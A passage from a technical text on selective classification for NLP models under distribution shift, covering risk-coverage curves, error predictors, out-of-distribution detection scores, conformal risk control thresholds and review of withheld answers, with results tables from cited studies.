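risk = wrong answers / answered texts.

In the earlier invented calibration example, a model gets 45 of 60 texts right at a confidence of 0.95 and 26 of 40 at 0.65. Without a threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 29%. A threshold of 0.9 lowers coverage to 60% but risk only to 25%. The system withholds 26 correct answers to avoid 14 errors, and it still makes the other 15 errors. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered 71 texts without an error.

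A risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. The area under it is the average risk over those levels, so a smaller area is better.

For the additive classifier, a threshold of 0.9 rejects the correct "positive" label for "The cast is good", which has a confidence of 0.88, but accepts the incorrect label for the walkout sentence, which has a confidence of 0.976.

Temperature scaling does not help a classifier decide when to abstain, because with two labels it keeps texts in the same order of confidence and leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling improved calibration but not the choice of which inputs to answer. As shift grew, its classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Its experiments used artificial data and medical images.

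### Predicting errors with a second model

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran what was, as far as they knew, the first test of selective prediction on text from a new domain. They trained BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a second dataset that they kept out of development. They allowed themselves 2,000 labelled examples from a third dataset during development, and averaged their results over 20 choices of the second and third datasets.

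They then trained a separate model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. The table gives the share of questions each system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
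| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Confidence fell short because the same score corresponded to different accuracy in the two halves of the test. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unseen dataset. A single threshold therefore withheld too many answers on SQuAD and too few on the unseen dataset. The error predictor had almost no advantage over confidence when all the test questions came from one source. It worked best when the third dataset resembled the unseen one.

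A simpler method did slightly better but took more computation. It averaged BERT's probabilities over 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, and reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy.

These gains did not carry over well to NLI. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared several such methods on 17 datasets and found none that consistently beat using the model's confidence alone. The table gives the average risk, in percent, for BERT trained on MultiNLI. The last column covers tests built to mislead NLI models, including HANS.

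| Score | MultiNLI | Other NLI datasets | Misleading tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 5.5 | 16.5 | 28.4 |
| Average of 30 runs | 4.9 | 16.2 | 29.2 |
| Error predictor | 5.2 | 14.2 | 29.6 |

The error predictor helped on ordinary pairs from other datasets, but both alternatives did slightly worse than confidence on the misleading tests. Varshney and colleagues trained their error predictors only on source data, so labelled examples from a third domain might still help.

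### Abstention when a cue misleads

Abstaining helps least where a cue points to the wrong label. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) sorted MultiNLI pairs into six groups, by label and by whether they contained a negation word. They raised the confidence threshold until BERT answered only half of all pairs. Accuracy on the pairs it answered rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst group.

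A higher confidence threshold lowered accuracy on the worst group in a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour and the cue was gender. Jones and colleagues found that confident errors were disproportionately common in the worst groups of all five datasets they studied.

The additive classifier gives a negative review with one misleading "good" a confidence of 0.85, and one with two a confidence of 0.976. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removes the less misleading review and keeps the more misleading one.

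*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that training a model to abstain did little to improve its decisions about when to abstain, and that the apparent advantage of this training came largely from better answers.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

Instead of asking how sure the model is, a detector of out-of-distribution text estimates how unusual the input is compared with the training data. Common scores include:

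- **Distance between hidden states.** The developer computes the average hidden state μ_c of the training texts with each label c, and the covariance Σ, which describes how the states spread around those averages. The Mahalanobis score of a text with hidden state h is min over c of (h − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)ᵀ. It is equivalent to fitting a bell-shaped density around each label's average. Another option is the distance to the nearest training texts.
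- **Energy.** This is −log Σ exp(z_j), computed from the label scores z_j before the softmax. Scores of 2 and −1 give the same confidence as scores of 12 and 9, but their energies are −2.05 and −12.05. Higher energy counts as less familiar.
- **Perplexity.** A language model trained on source text estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. Perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_t | earlier words)), and it is high when the wording is surprising.

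Hidden states carry information about where a text comes from. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, plotted the hidden states of two collections of tweets from the same sentiment dataset. The collections were visibly separate in five of six language models. This was a visual check and did not test whether distance predicts errors.

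The best detector depends on which features of the text have changed. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish background shift, in which features unrelated to the label change, such as "movie" becoming "book", from semantic shift, in which the features that determine the label change, for example because new classes appear. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa on the source data, then compared GPT-2's perplexity with RoBERTa's confidence as detectors. AUROC, given here in percent, measures how well each score separates target texts from source texts.

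| Source and target | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, confidence | Accuracy, source → target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 93.8 → 94.4% |
| IMDB, Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 95.5 → 95.4% |
| SNLI, MultiNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 90.1 → 77.9% |
| Five news topics, other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | (new classes) |
| IMDB, reviews with the verdict reversed | 53.5 | 63.7 | not given |
| MultiNLI, HANS | 98.3 | 55.0 | not given |
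| MultiNLI, pairs with an antonym | 4.5 | 55.3 | not given |

Perplexity was better at recognizing new domains in 11 of 12 sentiment and NLI comparisons, and confidence was better at recognizing new classes.

### Unfamiliar text and wrong labels

Recognizing a new domain is of limited use for deciding when to abstain. For a model trained on SST-2, perplexity identified Yelp reviews almost perfectly, but the model was slightly more accurate on those reviews than on SST-2. Abstaining on all unfamiliar inputs would have discarded thousands of correct answers.

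The reverse failure, in which misleading inputs look familiar, is worse for confident misclassification. The reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited to reverse the verdict looked almost as familiar as the originals (AUROC 53.5). The antonym pairs looked more familiar than ordinary MultiNLI pairs because the hypothesis largely repeats the premise, and repetition is easy to predict. That overlap can also mislead an NLI model into answering "entailment". The walkout sentence would probably pass as familiar too, since each of its phrases is common in film reviews.

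HANS appears to be an exception, but this may be because its stilted template sentences raise perplexity. A naturally written pair with the subject and object swapped would lack that cue.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem is inherent in classifier-based detectors. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own labels, so an out-of-distribution input can resemble the training examples in those features and get a confident label. In their image tests, a model trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same hidden states as cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Abstention also requires identifying which labels are likely to be wrong, which even a perfect detector of new domains would not do.

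In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on four tasks, one of them SST-2, and tested them under nine kinds of shift, including bank customers' questions and financial tweets. None of the shifts involved sentiment data from a new domain. A score based only on distance from the source data ranked errors at close to chance level, with AUROCs of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one.

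Distance was much more useful for monitoring a stream of inputs. When every input began to come from a new domain, an alarm based on accumulated distance went off in 97–98% of simulated streams, after about 12 inputs on average. It almost never went off when the label mix changed, but a test comparing the counts of predicted labels with their usual frequencies detected 95–99% of those changes. A developer can use an alarm of this kind to decide when to collect new labels, even though it can't identify which answers are wrong.

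### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose the threshold so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. One version, conformal risk control, works as follows:

1. The developer sets a maximum risk α, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
2. For each candidate threshold, a program counts the answers and errors on labelled examples that the model did not train on. From these it computes an upper limit on the true risk.
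3. The program picks the threshold with the highest coverage whose limit is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, the system abstains on everything.

With n answers and no errors, the upper limit on the risk is 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 0.05, 25 error-free answers give a limit of 11.3%, and at least 29 are needed to certify a risk of 10%.

Another version returns a set of labels that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α. The system can answer when the set has a single label and abstain when it has several. However, the guarantee covers all the texts together, so it does not limit the risk of error among those the system answers. With α at 10%, Saeed and colleagues found that this risk exceeded 10% in 14 of 27 tests for the smaller Qwen3 model and 9 of 27 for the larger one.

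Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the labelled examples and future texts could swap places without changing any probabilities. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. In the earlier example of praise followed by "but", the risk at a confidence of 0.95 was 5% in the source domain and 21% in the target domain. With enough labelled source examples, the procedure would certify a risk below 10%, and it does not detect when the mix of texts changes.

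### Thresholds that did not transfer

Salem, Pontes and colleagues produced this failure with multiple-choice science questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). They set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mixture in which half the questions were hard. For Qwen3-4B, the risk exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. Using separate thresholds for each level of difficulty reduced that to zero. This solution requires knowing which groups matter and having labelled examples of each.

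They also moved thresholds between question sets. Thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam benchmark, let two of three models answer none of the science questions. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 28.8%, compared with 69.5% when the threshold came from the science questions themselves. With labels from the target, Llama's coverage rose quickly:

| Labelled target questions | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
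|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

Changing the prompt can invalidate a threshold even when the domain stays the same. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the model's risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

Saeed and colleagues obtained similar results on classification tasks. With a maximum risk of 5%, thresholds certified only on source data let their models answer at most 1.4% of shifted inputs on average. With a maximum of 10%, they also used labelled data from two other domains to certify a threshold on plain confidence, but the smaller model still exceeded the limit in 15 of 27 tests. A learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced this to 5 tests. On bank questions and financial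 tweets, no threshold could have helped much, because 30–60% of the smaller model's most confident answers were wrong.

### Unknown mixtures of known domains

If the target is a new mixture of domains for which labelled examples already exist, a threshold can adapt without new labels. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a second classifier to estimate the probability λ_k that an input comes from domain k. They give each label a score that is higher when the label fits the input less well, and choose the smallest cutoff q for which

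Σ λ_k m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where n_k is the number of labelled examples from domain k, and m_k(q) is how many of their correct labels score at most q. The returned set contains every label that scores at most q. If the λ_k are accurate, examples from the relevant domains count for more and the guarantee holds again.

The method stayed close to its 95% target across 100 random mixtures of images from 26 domains, while the standard method fell short on some. A variant that needs no domain labels gives more weight to examples similar to the input. Wang and colleagues tested this variant on trivia and mathematics questions, where it detected a language model's wrong answers at a steadier rate than the standard method.

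The experiments did not include sentiment or NLI. To address the example above, a developer could treat reviews with praise before a "but" as one of the domains. The method can't help with a kind of text that is missing from the labelled examples.

### Where the withheld cases go

A system that abstains on a text can pass it to a person, to a stronger model, or back to the classifier after rewriting. A stronger model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. Saeed and colleagues cite work showing that cheap classification models and large language models acting as judges fail on the same items. In the study by Rajiv and colleagues, the encoder had also misclassified most of the Japanese complaints that language models missed.

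People can check only a limited number of texts. When Zheng and colleagues applied their financial name-finding model to tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score could separate out a usefully large group of error-free sentences.

The right threshold for abstaining depends on the losses assigned to checking a text and to giving a wrong label. If these are 1 and 20, a system with calibrated confidence p should abstain when 20 × (1 − p) is more than 1, which means when p is below 0.95. The system's confidence on the walkout sentence is 0.976, so the expected loss appears to be 0.48 and the system answers. The correct probability of "positive" in the target domain was 0.43, so the actual expected loss is 20 × 0.57, or 11.4.

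Reviewers who see only the withheld texts will never find that error, so they also need to check a random sample of the answered ones. If a quarter of those answers are wrong, as in the first example of this section, ten random checks have a 94% chance of finding at least one error. The labels from these checks can also help set a threshold for the new domain.
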